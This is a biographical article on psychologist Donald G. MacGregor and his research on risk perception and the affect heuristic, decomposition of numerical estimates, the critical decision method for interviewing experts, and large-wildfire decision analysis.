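# Donald G. MacGregor: his career in research on judgment, risk and human extinction

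## Training, employers and the risk research with Paul Slovic

Donald G. MacGregor is an American psychologist who works in judgment and decision research, the study of how people estimate, judge and choose, and how they could do so better. With three co-authors, he wrote a chapter on how feelings shape people's sense of danger. He has also tested ways of breaking hard numerical estimates into easier parts, and has written for the US Forest Service about decisions on large wildfires. In 2009 he published two papers with Bruce Tonn, one of which presents a scenario of human extinction. He did this work at Decision Research, a research institute in Eugene, Oregon, and at his own consulting firm, MacGregor-Bates, Inc., also in Oregon.

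There is little public information about MacGregor's training. The Planetary Society, a space-advocacy organization, describes him in its short profile *Donald MacGregor* as a psychologist specializing in public attitudes to technological hazards. The title page of *Microbiologists' Perceptions of Planetary Protection*, a 2001 report he wrote with Margaret Race of the SETI Institute, lists a Ph.D. after his name. Neither source gives the university or year of the degree.

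His publications are a better guide to dates. His earliest item in Decision Research's *Reports & Presentations* is *Categorical confidence*, a 1983 paper with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. Its number, 81-10, suggests that the work began in 1981. Two more reports followed in 1984. One, with Lichtenstein, was on base-rate problems, in which a person must combine how common something is with evidence about a single case. The other was a paper on public reaction to risk analysis for a government workshop in Los Angeles. This early work already covered his two long-running interests, helping people to reason with numbers and finding out what frightens them.

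The same list continues to 2001 and includes a report on community relations and a survey of baby boomers' retirement plans. A separate bibliography page, *Author: Donald MacGregor*, adds three journal articles from the 1980s that focus more on computing and expertise. The last, from 1989, presented the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes experts back through a real, difficult incident.

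MacGregor's work at his private firm, MacGregor-Bates, overlapped with his work for Decision Research. An Army report on work done in 1986 and 1987 already names the firm, and he continued to write reports for the institute for well over a decade after that. *Decision Modeling for Analyzing Fire Action Outcomes* (MacGregor and González-Cabán, 2008) lists him as President of MacGregor-Bates and does not mention Decision Research. The Planetary Society credits him with founding the firm but gives no date; the Army report suggests it was in the 1980s.

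Databases confuse him with other MacGregors, most likely with Jim MacGregor, who has taught in Canada since 1979 and whose interests, as listed in the University of Victoria's *Dr. Jim MacGregor*, include problem solving and human factors. The evidence that the Oregon consultant is Slovic's co-author comes mostly from his space work. The Planetary Society profiles the founder of MacGregor Bates, and its magazine carried a survey that MacGregor ran from Decision Research. The wildfire report also helps a little, because it starts from the idea of breaking problems into parts and cites his 2001 chapter on forecasting.

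### Decision Research

MacGregor wrote most of his work on risk with the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic founded Decision Research in 1976 with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, according to the Alliance for Decision Education's *Paul Slovic, Ph.D*. MacGregor wrote his first listed report with two of these three founders. Slovic became the institute's president and, from 1986, was also a professor of psychology at the University of Oregon.

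Decision Research describes its clients as private companies, nonprofit organizations, and federal and international agencies. Its subjects include aviation, finance, health care and terrorism. Much of the money came project by project. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supported the writing of the chapter on feelings and risk. Another NSF award, recorded on the grants database Grantome, made Decision Research responsible for designing a prototype national survey of attitudes to risk. The US space agency NASA and the SETI Institute paid for the survey about Mars. This way of working probably explains some of the variety in MacGregor's publications, which cover topics as different as retirement savings and Martian microbes.

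The Mars report carried the letterhead of "Decision Science Research Institute, Inc.", at the Eugene address that Decision Research used. More recently, the Oregon Research Institute (ORI) has listed a Decision Research Center of its own. ORI's profiles of Robert Mauro and Robin Gregory list both as senior scientists there, while Decision Research's profile of Mauro places him at Decision Research and doesn't mention ORI. This suggests that the older institute became a center within ORI, but none of the three profiles gives the date or terms of the change.

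### The affect heuristic

Risk perception is how people judge the danger of something, as distinct from measured rates of harm. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and others noticed that the riskier people judged a hazard to be, the less beneficial they tended to judge it. People rated smoking and food additives high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays low in risk and high in benefit. But actual risks and benefits tend to rise together, if they are related at all, because societies tend to ban activities that are dangerous and useless. The inverse pattern therefore seemed to come from how people judged the hazards.

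Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, offer an explanation. The text is a reprint of a 2002 book chapter by Slovic, Melissa Finucane, Ellen Peters and MacGregor. "Affect" in their usage is the quick feeling that something is good or bad, the kind of thing a reader notices on meeting the word "treasure" or the word "hate". Their account goes roughly like this:

1. Experience attaches good or bad feelings to the images people carry in their heads, where "images" covers words, sounds and ideas as well as pictures.
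2. When a judgment comes due, people consult this stock of feelings. The overall impression arrives sooner, and with less effort, than a weighing of pros and cons would.
3. The impression then stands in for the answer. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the affect heuristic is the use of a feeling as a shortcut when judging risks and benefits.

This account would explain the 1978 puzzle. A person who likes nuclear power judges both its risks and its benefits by that feeling, and so rates the risks low and the benefits high. A person who dislikes it does the reverse.

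Slovic ran the most important experiments here with other collaborators, not MacGregor. Ali Alhakami and Slovic showed in 1994 that the strength of the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on how good or bad people felt about the activity. In 2000, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson manipulated that feeling. They told people that either the risk or the benefit of a technology was high or low, then measured how people judged the other quality. People told that the risk was low judged the benefit to be higher, and people told that the benefit was low judged the risk to be higher. In a second experiment they put people under time pressure, on the theory that people with less time to think rely more on feeling, and the inverse relation grew much stronger.

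In the first of these experiments, telling people that a technology's risk was high lowered their estimates of its benefit. If they had simply inferred the benefit from the risk, their estimates should have risen. Assuming society forbids dangerous things that do no good, a dangerous technology still in use presumably does some good. The result is therefore hard to explain without something like a shared feeling behind both judgments.

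Experts showed the same pattern. In 1999, Slovic and others surveyed members of the British Toxicological Society and had them rate 30 chemical items, including benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97 respondents, 95 gave higher risks to the chemicals they had rated as bad, although one would expect uniformly low answers for such small exposures. The median correlation between feeling and judged risk was −0.50.

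The second, less intuitive half of the theory concerns numbers. It holds that a number affects people's judgment only to the extent that they can tell whether it is good or bad. Slovic and Amos Tversky had come across an example in the 1980s. On a scale from 0 to 20, people gave a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 an average attractiveness rating of 9.4. When the bet also carried 29 chances in 36 of losing five cents, which makes it strictly worse, the average rating rose to 14.9. The effect also held for choices. Among 96 Oregon students, 33.3% of those offered the plain bet preferred it to a sure $2, compared with 60.8% of those offered the bet with the small loss. It is hard to judge how good $9 is on its own, but easy to see that it is a good prize when the possible loss is only five cents.

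Slovic found the same thing with human lives. One group's mean support for an airport-safety measure expected to save 150 lives was 10.4 out of 20, while another group's support for a measure expected to save 98% of 150 lives was 13.6. Even saving 85% of the 150 lives drew slightly more support than saving all of them, although only the 98% and 95% versions differed reliably from the version without a percentage. A percentage is easier to judge than a number of lives because people can see that 98% is close to the maximum.

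Percentages and odds influence people this strongly only when the outcome itself stirs little emotion. When the outcome is vivid, such as a jackpot or a cancer, Slovic and colleagues expect people to respond to the mere possibility and give little weight to the odds. They use this to explain why assurances about tiny probabilities do so little to calm fears of nuclear power.

One can object that a theory which lets probability count for a great deal in one case and almost nothing in the next risks being able to explain any result. The bet with the five-cent loss illustrates the problem. Slovic and Tversky first explained it by how easily each part of a bet translates onto the rating scale, without any appeal to feeling. Norm theory, which holds that people compare a thing with others of its kind, explains it too. The plain bet is a mediocre member of the class of bets with no losses, while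 the altered one is a good member of the class of bets with both gains and losses. As the chapter replies, this explanation is consistent with an affective one, but that means results from the bet cannot distinguish between them. A better test needs a measure of feeling taken separately from the judgment that the feeling is supposed to explain. The toxicologists' ratings and the study of images both supply one, and MacGregor's own part is easiest to see in the study of images.

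The chapter also argues that affect helps people make good decisions, citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to the front of the brain. These patients could still reason but had lost the ability to attach feelings to future outcomes. In a card game, healthy players learned to avoid decks that usually paid well but occasionally produced large losses. The patients did not, and lost a good deal of money. Slovic and colleagues think relying on affect works well when experience has taught people how an outcome will feel, and badly when it has not. Their main example of it working badly is smoking, since more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start if they could choose again. The same four authors returned to the subject in 2004, in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*.

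### Images, wording and Mars

To measure images, the researcher gives a word or phrase and the respondent reports the first thing that comes to mind. They repeat this up to half a dozen times, and the respondent then scores each image from −2 to +2. One person's images of San Diego (good beaches, the zoo, a busy freeway) added up to 10, and the same person's images of Denver added up to 1. In work that Slovic and others published in 1991, such totals predicted where people went on vacation over the next 18 months. MacGregor helped develop this line of research. Decision Research lists a 1998 report, *Imagery, affect, and decision making*, by Slovic, MacGregor and Peters.

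He applied the idea to the stock market as lead author of *Imagery, affect and financial judgment* (2000). Standard finance theory holds that a security's price should follow from the fundamentals of the business. But a company selling shares to the public for the first time has little history to study, so investors' impressions matter more. In the study, advanced business students in a securities-analysis course made a set of judgments about industry groups from the New York Stock Exchange. According to the later chapter by Slovic and colleagues, the study found that feelings attached to images predicted preferences for investing in new companies.

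These were students giving opinions in a course, not professionals risking money. Work by Yoav Ganzach in 2001 suggests that the effect should hold for unfamiliar investments. Analysts judging unfamiliar stocks rated the ones they liked as both safer and more profitable, as the affect heuristic predicts. For familiar stocks, perceived risk and return rose together, much as textbooks describe. New share issues are unfamiliar, so MacGregor's finding is consistent with Ganzach's. Together they also suggest that people rely less on the shortcut as they get to know what they are judging, though the toxicologists, who presumably knew their chemicals, are hard to reconcile with that view.

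In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose opinions can decide whether a hospital discharges a psychiatric patient. The clinicians judged how likely a patient was to commit violence within six months of discharge. Some of them first saw another expert's assessment, and the researchers varied only its wording. Of the clinicians told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of being violent.

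The two statements describe the same risk, and the wording alone about doubled the refusals. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind. Their unpublished follow-up work supports this explanation. A 10% or 20% chance made people picture one person who would probably hurt nobody, whereas "20 out of 100" made them picture the twenty who would hurt someone. One respondent pictured "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". The experiment is a stronger demonstration than the finance study, because the participants were experienced professionals making the kind of decision they make at work, and because only the wording changed. It cannot show which wording is better, since the 41% refusal rate may have been too cautious or the 21% rate too relaxed.

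In 1998, MacGregor, Slovic and Race issued *Lay and Expert Perceptions of Planetary Protection*, a report on a hazard nobody had experienced. Planetary protection is the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying living things between worlds. NASA was planning to bring samples back from Mars, and the researchers wanted to know what the public would think of the plan before it became controversial. The report appeared during a collaboration on risk perception that ran from 1994 to 2000, according to Race's curriculum vitae, kept by the SETI Institute (2018).

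They compared members of The Planetary Society, university students, and life scientists from outside space research. The Society's members found the questionnaire in a special issue of its magazine on planetary protection, and 3,940 people in the United States and Canada replied. The other two groups read a synopsis of the issue before answering. The short report does not give the size of either group.

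Large majorities in every group wanted to treat anything from Mars as hazardous until proven otherwise, and the life scientists were the most insistent. Very few thought this was a reason not to explore Mars. Contamination from Mars missions ranked near the bottom of a list of hazards that included ozone depletion and pesticides in food. The groups disagreed about whether it was morally wrong to introduce life from Earth onto another planet. Just over half of the life scientists (50.4%) thought it was, compared with about a third of the students and 17.8% of the Society's members. All three groups trusted NASA to carry out a sample return, but they had less trust that it would respect public opinion or be honest about the risks. Only about a third of the students expressed moderate or high trust in NASA on either point.

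When asked whether life from Earth or Mars could survive on the other planet, most students thought of life as fragile and suited to its own niche, so that organisms from either planet would die on the other. The other two groups were less consistent, and leaned towards thinking that Earth life might survive on Mars but that Martian life would not survive on Earth. Many people in all the groups answered "don't know", which MacGregor and colleagues took as a sign that opinions were half-formed and could easily change. They also thought that Mars might have ranked low on the list of hazards more because people had heard little about it than because of the risk itself.

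That caution seems right, and the sample is another reason for it. People who join a space society, read an issue of its magazine on the subject and return the questionnaire are not a cross-section of the public. The survey is more informative about differences within that group. Of the members, 1,027 belonged to an environmental organization, and MacGregor and colleagues separated out those in Greenpeace as a rough marker of activism. Compared with members with no such affiliation, the Greenpeace members saw contamination as more of a threat (2.79 against 2.68 on the report's scale) and trusted NASA less (2.62 against 2.79). The two groups had almost the same view of the benefits of space exploration.

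This result from MacGregor's own data does not quite fit the affect heuristic, which implies that people who see more danger in a technology should also see less benefit in it, because a single feeling drives both judgments. The result is weak evidence, though, because the gap in perceived threat was small and the benefit questions were about exploration in general rather than samples from Mars. The report ended by calling for surveys of other experts, including microbiologists, and MacGregor and Race took up that suggestion in their 2001 report.

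## Breaking a hard estimate into parts

MacGregor's work on helping people reason with numbers centers on decomposition, which means breaking a hard problem into easier parts, solving each part, and recombining the results. The alternative is a global estimate, a single direct guess at the quantity.

As an invented example, suppose someone wants to estimate how many bottles of sunscreen a country buys in a year. Few people have any sense of the total, but they may have some idea of how many people buy sunscreen and how many bottles a typical buyer buys. If the true figures are 2 million buyers and 3 bottles each, the country buys 6 million bottles. An estimator who puts both figures 20% too high gets 2.4 million buyers and 3.6 bottles each, or 8.64 million bottles. That is 44% too high, because the errors multiply (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*,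 use the same arithmetic to warn that decomposition is less safe than it looks. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. With buyers 20% too high and bottles per buyer 20% too low, the estimate would be 5.76 million, only 4% too low.

So decomposition should help when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts do not tend to rise together. Researchers in this field test whether it helps by using the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1. In the sunscreen example, guesses of 3 million and 12 million bottles would both score 2.

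### The early tests

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, ran one of the first experiments. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly assigned 151 people to answer problems in either direct or decomposed form. One problem asked how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. The decomposed form led to better answers, especially on subjects people knew little about. In 1988 MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a similar study, *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, with questions such as the value of the cars the United States had imported the year before. They also found that decomposition improved accuracy.

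By the early 1990s the method therefore looked useful almost everywhere. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that it was not. They thought it would help mainly with very large or very small numbers that people did not already know. Someone with no intuition for such a number tends to replace it with a more reasonable-looking one, so that large quantities come out too small and tiny ones too large. Breaking up the problem lets people work with numbers they can handle. (Armstrong had an embarrassing example of his own. His 1975 paper gave the number of cards mailed to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. He and his co-authors missed the mistake in proofreading, and other researchers then cited the figure without question.)

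MacGregor and Armstrong first went back to the two earlier studies. In six problems from the 1988 data, the true answer had more than seven digits and people's guesses varied widely. For these, decomposition cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. In five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. They already had the data when they chose the dividing lines, partly to get groups of similar size, so the result was only suggestive and they needed to test it with new problems and new people.

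### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to make either global or decomposed estimates, and collected 1,078 estimates across 10 problems. The researchers wrote the breakdowns, so people in the decomposed condition only had to estimate the parts. The table gives the average error ratio for each version. The last column divides the global ratio by the decomposed one, so a figure above 1 means decomposition helped.

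| Problem | Correct answer | Global | Decomposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.10 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.54 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
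| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.71 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.26 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.74 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.61 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities and worse on three of the four small ones, much as they had predicted. But among the large quantities, only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically reliable. Decomposition also reliably improved estimates of the coin, even though it is a small, familiar quantity.

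The method worked best on the auto accidents problem. The true figure was 24.1 million, but the middle half of the global guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, so nearly everyone guessed far too low. Decomposition brought the error ratio down from 93.33 to 1.86, though the second figure may understate the error. According to the paper's data on spread, a quarter of the decomposed estimates were about 1.2 million or less, at least 20 times too low, and another quarter were 63 million or more. Even if everyone else had been exactly right, the average ratio would have been about 2.7, which is still far below 93.33.

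For Argentine immigrants, decomposition made the estimates worse, raising the error ratio from 4.89 to 46.77. People rated their knowledge of this subject about as low as their knowledge of world wheat production (2.15 and 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 10), so ignorance alone cannot explain why decomposition helped with wheat and hurt here. People agreed more closely about the parts of the wheat estimate than about its total, but their guesses at each part of the immigrant estimate varied as much as their guesses at the total. Decomposition therefore replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The errors were also not independent. More than three-quarters of the decomposed answers were above the true figure of 2,800, and a quarter were above half a million.

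MacGregor and Armstrong were surprised that people had trouble estimating even the US population, one part of the immigrant estimate. The median guess was off by a factor of 1.97. They note that a forecaster could look this number up. That would have helped, but a twofold error in one part accounts for only a small share of a 47-fold error in the answer.

### How big was the gain?

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for the six large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", which is misleading. They subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the global one for each problem and took the median of the six differences, which is 19.78. A difference of about 20 could mean a fall from 21 to 1 or from 120 to 100, and only the first is about a 20-fold improvement.

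Dividing one ratio by the other, as in the table's last column, gives a median gain of about 4.2. The geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is 4.7. So decomposition typically made estimates of large quantities four or five times more accurate, still a large gain. The same correction reduces the apparent harm to estimates of small quantities. The paper reports a 458% increase in their error, but the median decomposed error ratio was about 1.5 times the global one.

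The result also depends on the cut-off between large and small numbers, which MacGregor and Armstrong admit was somewhat arbitrary. They first defined an extreme number as one with more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more after reanalyzing the earlier studies. The change moved one problem in the new experiment into the large group. This was the area of the United States, a seven-digit number, which showed the second-largest gain as a ratio. Under the original definition, the median difference for the large quantities would have been 7.38 instead of 19.78, and the median gain as a ratio would have been 1.74. The median harm for the small quantities would have almost disappeared. There is no sign that they changed the rule to improve the new results, but with only ten problems, one borderline case makes a large difference. A change of units can also make a number extreme,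 as when someone gives the distance from New York to San Francisco in inches, and they had no solution to this problem.

Decomposition seems to work by preventing very large errors, but it did not make estimates more likely to be close to the truth. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of the global estimates came within 10% of the true value, compared with 9.0% of the decomposed ones. Both groups greatly overestimated their accuracy. The global group thought 38.9% of their answers were that close and the decomposed group thought 32.6% were, so working through the parts made people slightly less confident.

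### When to use it

The 1994 paper ends with a procedure for deciding whether to break an estimate into parts. The forecaster first asks people how much they know about the quantity. If they know little, about 20 people make trial estimates to see whether the number is likely to have seven digits or more. If it is, the forecaster compares how much people disagree under each method and uses global estimates if people disagree less on those.

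The paper's own data show a flaw in the last step. People's global guesses about auto accidents varied less than their decomposed ones, so anyone following the procedure would have rejected decomposition for the problem where it helped most. The global guesses were close together because they were all too low. For the other five large quantities, following the rule leads to the more accurate method.

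MacGregor gives more general advice in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), a chapter in a forecasting handbook that Armstrong edited. He recommends decomposition mostly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or more or in an unfamiliar unit. He advises forecasters to use it only if they can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the whole. He says they should combine several estimates where possible, and can also break up the same problem in several ways and reconcile the answers.

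He also warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors. In the same handbook, Armstrong's (2001) *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* recommends adding parts instead when their errors are closely related. In the sunscreen example, if a forecaster's estimates of sales in the north and south are both 20% too high, their total is also 20% too high, whereas multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high.

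Combining several people's estimates helps less when everyone makes the same mistake, as with the auto accidents. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found an extreme case in which averaging thirty answers from the same AI model typically cut the error by only 1.7%. Breaking one problem down in several different ways might help more, because each breakdown can produce different errors. MacGregor and Lichtenstein tried something similar in 1991 and found that people given two conflicting estimates of the same quantity generally chose a value between them.

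Armstrong did much to spread the idea. His handbook chapter lists "Decompose the problem into parts" among 139 principles of forecasting and rates the evidence for it as strong, citing MacGregor's chapter among others. The chapter keeps the conditions about uncertainty, extreme numbers and easier parts. *Forecasting Principles* (Green, Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports that MacGregor's chapter summarized 15 tests from three studies and found that decomposition reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high, which is much less than a 20-fold improvement.

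Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite a review of 16 studies of forecasting in general, in all of which decomposition improved accuracy. The average reduction in error was 35% in the eight studies that measured it. But a study could count as a success even if decomposition did worse on some problems, as it did on four out of ten in the 1994 experiment. Armstrong was a co-author of the review and of two of the three early experiments, so tests by other people matter more here than they usually would.

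### Later tests, and who makes the breakdown

One such test, Connolly and Dean's (1997) *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, examined how sure people are of their estimates by asking for ranges of possible working times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of these ranges, where very few should have fallen. Breaking the task into parts did not help, but a procedure that encouraged people to set generous upper and lower limits did. This fits the 1994 result, in which decomposition reduced overconfidence only slightly.

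Breaking an estimate into parts has worked better for probabilities. In the experiments reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either by judging a probability directly or by judging component probabilities that the researchers then combined mathematically. The combined judgments were more accurate and more consistent from one occasion to the next, probably because combining the components evened out random errors and moderated judgments that were too extreme.

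People's direct forecasts can conflict with what their judgments about the parts imply. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in 2019 to forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. The participants also judged how likely each move was to succeed and what chance of success the decision-maker would require. Nearly 64% of them made at least one direct forecast that conflicted with these judgments, for example by rating a move unlikely although they thought its chances were good enough for the decision-maker. When the researchers asked for the forecast again, most of the conflicts remained. This suggests that people rarely do this kind of breakdown in their heads, though it does not show whether the direct forecast or the one implied by the parts is wrong.

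In most of this research, the experimenters supplied the breakdown. This is a serious limit because forecasters have to invent their own, and a poor one can produce a very bad estimate, as the Argentine immigrants problem shows. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic had already worked on this in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989), where they trained people to build their own breakdowns to check an answer someone had given them. The trainees could build complete and useful breakdowns, but wrong facts in them could seriously bias the result.

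In the newest test, participants also had to work out the breakdown themselves. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 240 people into groups of four to answer estimation questions in online chatrooms. They told half of the groups to break each problem into smaller steps and the other half to share and combine their initial guesses. The decomposition groups made smaller errors, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

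In a further experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had 80 people use decomposition in groups and another 80 use it alone. Both sets of people improved on their first guesses, and those in groups improved more, perhaps because they could correct one another's assumptions. The evidence for people working alone, the case MacGregor studied, is weaker than it looks. The experiment had no comparison group of people who reconsidered the questions alone without breaking them up, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The answer to one of the example questions, about the number of steps in the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, is 206. If decomposition helps with numbers that small, the seven-digit rule is too strict, and a better test is probably whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

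## Consulting on how experts decide in emergencies

Decomposition suits people who have little sense of the answer and enough time to work it out, but much of MacGregor's consulting concerned experts who know their work well and may have only minutes to act. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), written for the US Army, describes a way of interviewing such experts. Gary Klein ran Klein Associates, a small industrial-psychology company in Ohio. The Army wanted better training and computer aids for its commanders, and both depended on finding out what skilled people know.

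Simply asking them does not work well. Much of an expert's everyday knowledge has become automatic, so it is hard to put into words. Laboratory researchers often use unfamiliar puzzles instead, but on those an expert is a novice like anyone else. Klein and MacGregor looked in between, at real incidents unusual enough to stretch an expert's skill. Their technique, the critical decision method, adapts an older interview method that J. C. Flanagan published in 1954. It goes roughly like this:

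1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident in which experience made a difference. It should be recent, though people seemed to remember such events well even after a year or more. Incidents with mistakes in them are especially useful.
2. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions. The two then go back over it and build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each stage, often with the help of a map that the expert draws.
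3. The interviewer marks the decision points, the moments when someone could have acted differently. An option counts even if it would have occurred only to a less experienced officer.
4. At each point the interviewer asks about cues, goals and options. What did the expert see, hear or smell? Which earlier incident came to mind? What information was missing, and where would a beginner have gone wrong?

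### The tanker fire

An appendix prints in full one fire chief's story about a tanker truck that overturned and caught fire on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour. The chief had never dealt with a tanker fire before. The truck carried a full load of jet fuel, and a second tanker stood about fifty feet behind it.

The dispatcher had mentioned only a tractor-trailer and given the wrong location. On his way, the chief saw a column of black smoke somewhere else and drove towards it. He found the tanker on its side, torn open lengthwise, and felt relieved, because he thought an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. While helping the injured driver away, he asked what the truck was carrying. About thirty seconds after arriving, he radioed a corrected address and called for a rescue unit, police to stop the traffic, and a unit that could spray foam.

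The flames were burning straight up and did not seem likely to spread much, but the truck's other fuel tanks could still explode, so the chief kept his crews back until streams of water were in place to protect them. Two foam units then attacked the fire from either end. He thought he had the fire under control when a storm sewer blew up behind him. Burning fuel had got into the drains, and he recognized that he could not manage both the sewers and the tanker. He called another alarm and put the next chief who arrived in charge of the sewers.

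The chief's decisions depended a good deal on cues, including the smoke, the shape of the tear and the direction of the flames. In the account, the chief never draws up two plans and compares them.

### Acting on the first workable option

Klein and MacGregor explain this with the recognition-primed decision model. An expert recognizes the situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind what to aim for, what to watch, what to expect and a typical response. Textbook decision analysis takes time because a person lists every option, puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Klein and MacGregor cite studies in which analytical strategies failed when people had less than a minute to respond.

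In the simplest case the expert carries out that response, like a commander who sees that a fire in a laundry chute has reached the top floor and calls a second alarm. With a little more time, the expert first imagines the action to check that it will work. In the hardest cases the first idea fails this check and the expert moves on to the next. One commander, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered three options in turn without comparing them. He thought of the usual harness and saw that it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and went ahead.

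The model describes what people do, which may not give the best result. The evidence for it comes largely from what experts say afterwards. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that vivid events can distort memory and that people's explanations may not match how they thought. The chief told his story 18 months after the fire, and could easily have forgotten a plan that he considered for two seconds and dropped. His case also does not quite fit the model, because he can't have been matching the fire to earlier tanker fires. He must have recognized parts of it, such as how fuel burns, and put them together.

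The method also risks circularity, because the interviewers based some of their questions on the model and then inferred from the answers how each decision had been made. The 1988 report offers little check on accuracy beyond the fact that the experts were generally pleased with the write-ups. It has better evidence that the method is useful. Interviews with paramedics produced a list of early signs of a heart attack, which became the basis for a training videotape. Another client abandoned a plan to build a computer system that would imitate its data analysts after reading short accounts of how they worked.

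MacGregor probably did not invent the critical decision method. *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website, credits it to Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in 1988 and does not mention MacGregor. That date looks a little late, since the Army report traces the method to a study of city fire commanders that those three published in 1985. But MacGregor co-wrote the 1988 report and was the third author of *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989), the journal article that presented the method to other researchers. Neither publication is known to divide the credit further. The part of the report closest to his earlier work is its long review of judgment research, which cites a paper by Fischhoff and MacGregor.

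### Taking a wildfire apart

MacGregor-Bates later worked for the US Forest Service under research agreements whose numbers begin with 02 and 09, which probably stand for 2002 and 2009. His usual co-author was Armando González-Cabán, an economist at the agency. They first set out their approach in an undated conference paper, *An Event-Frame Model for Decomposition and Reconstruction of Large-Fire Decision Processes*. It probably dates from 2002 or soon after, since it acknowledges the first of these agreements and cites nothing later than 2001.

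Fire crews stop most fires on US public land at an acre or two. Fewer than 1% become exceptionally large or destructive, and officials then review what went wrong. Reviewers usually work backward from the damage to an immediate cause, such as the weather, a piece of equipment or somebody's error. MacGregor and Gonzalez-Caban thought this missed less direct causes. They drew on Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's study of the accident on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. The original analysis had concentrated on engineering, but she found that the organization's decisions had also affected the chances of failure.

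Their model therefore has three levels. Laws and public attitudes make up the social level, and an agency's policies, plans and incentives make up the organizational level. Both influence the third level, the decisions that managers make during the fire. For instance, an air-quality law may have ruled out an option long before the fire started. The analyst places the managers' decisions on a timeline as "event-frames", each recording the goals, options, expected outcomes, uncertainties and costs at that moment.

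MacGregor and González-Cabán published the full version in their 2008 report, which puts events in the environment, such as a change in the weather, on the same timeline as the managers' responses. The researchers take the outline from official documents, but a shift plan records only the tactic that managers chose, so they also interview the people involved. They ask what those people were noticing, which past fires came to mind and what would have changed their decision. These questions closely resemble those of the critical decision method.

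They tried the model on the Fork Fire, which began in northern California on August 11, 1996. Rough ground delayed the first crews by over an hour, and by then the fire covered about two acres. At 3 a.m. managers ordered an outside management team. An hour later a weather cell drove the fire past 100 acres, and soon after 5 a.m. they ordered a more senior team, which arrived about twelve hours later. The fire eventually burned 82,980 acres. On the timeline, control passes from local crews to one team and then to two teams in separate zones.

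Local knowledge mattered in the first hours and still mattered several days later, but it could fail to reach the people who needed it when one team handed over to another. MacGregor and González-Cabán also found that the decision to call for a bigger team depended partly on whether officers felt they could cope. This finding applies the idea of affect, from MacGregor's work with Slovic, to fire management. In their second case, the Old Fire of 2003 in southern California, managers had made some of the decisions in advance, when planning for a disaster they expected.

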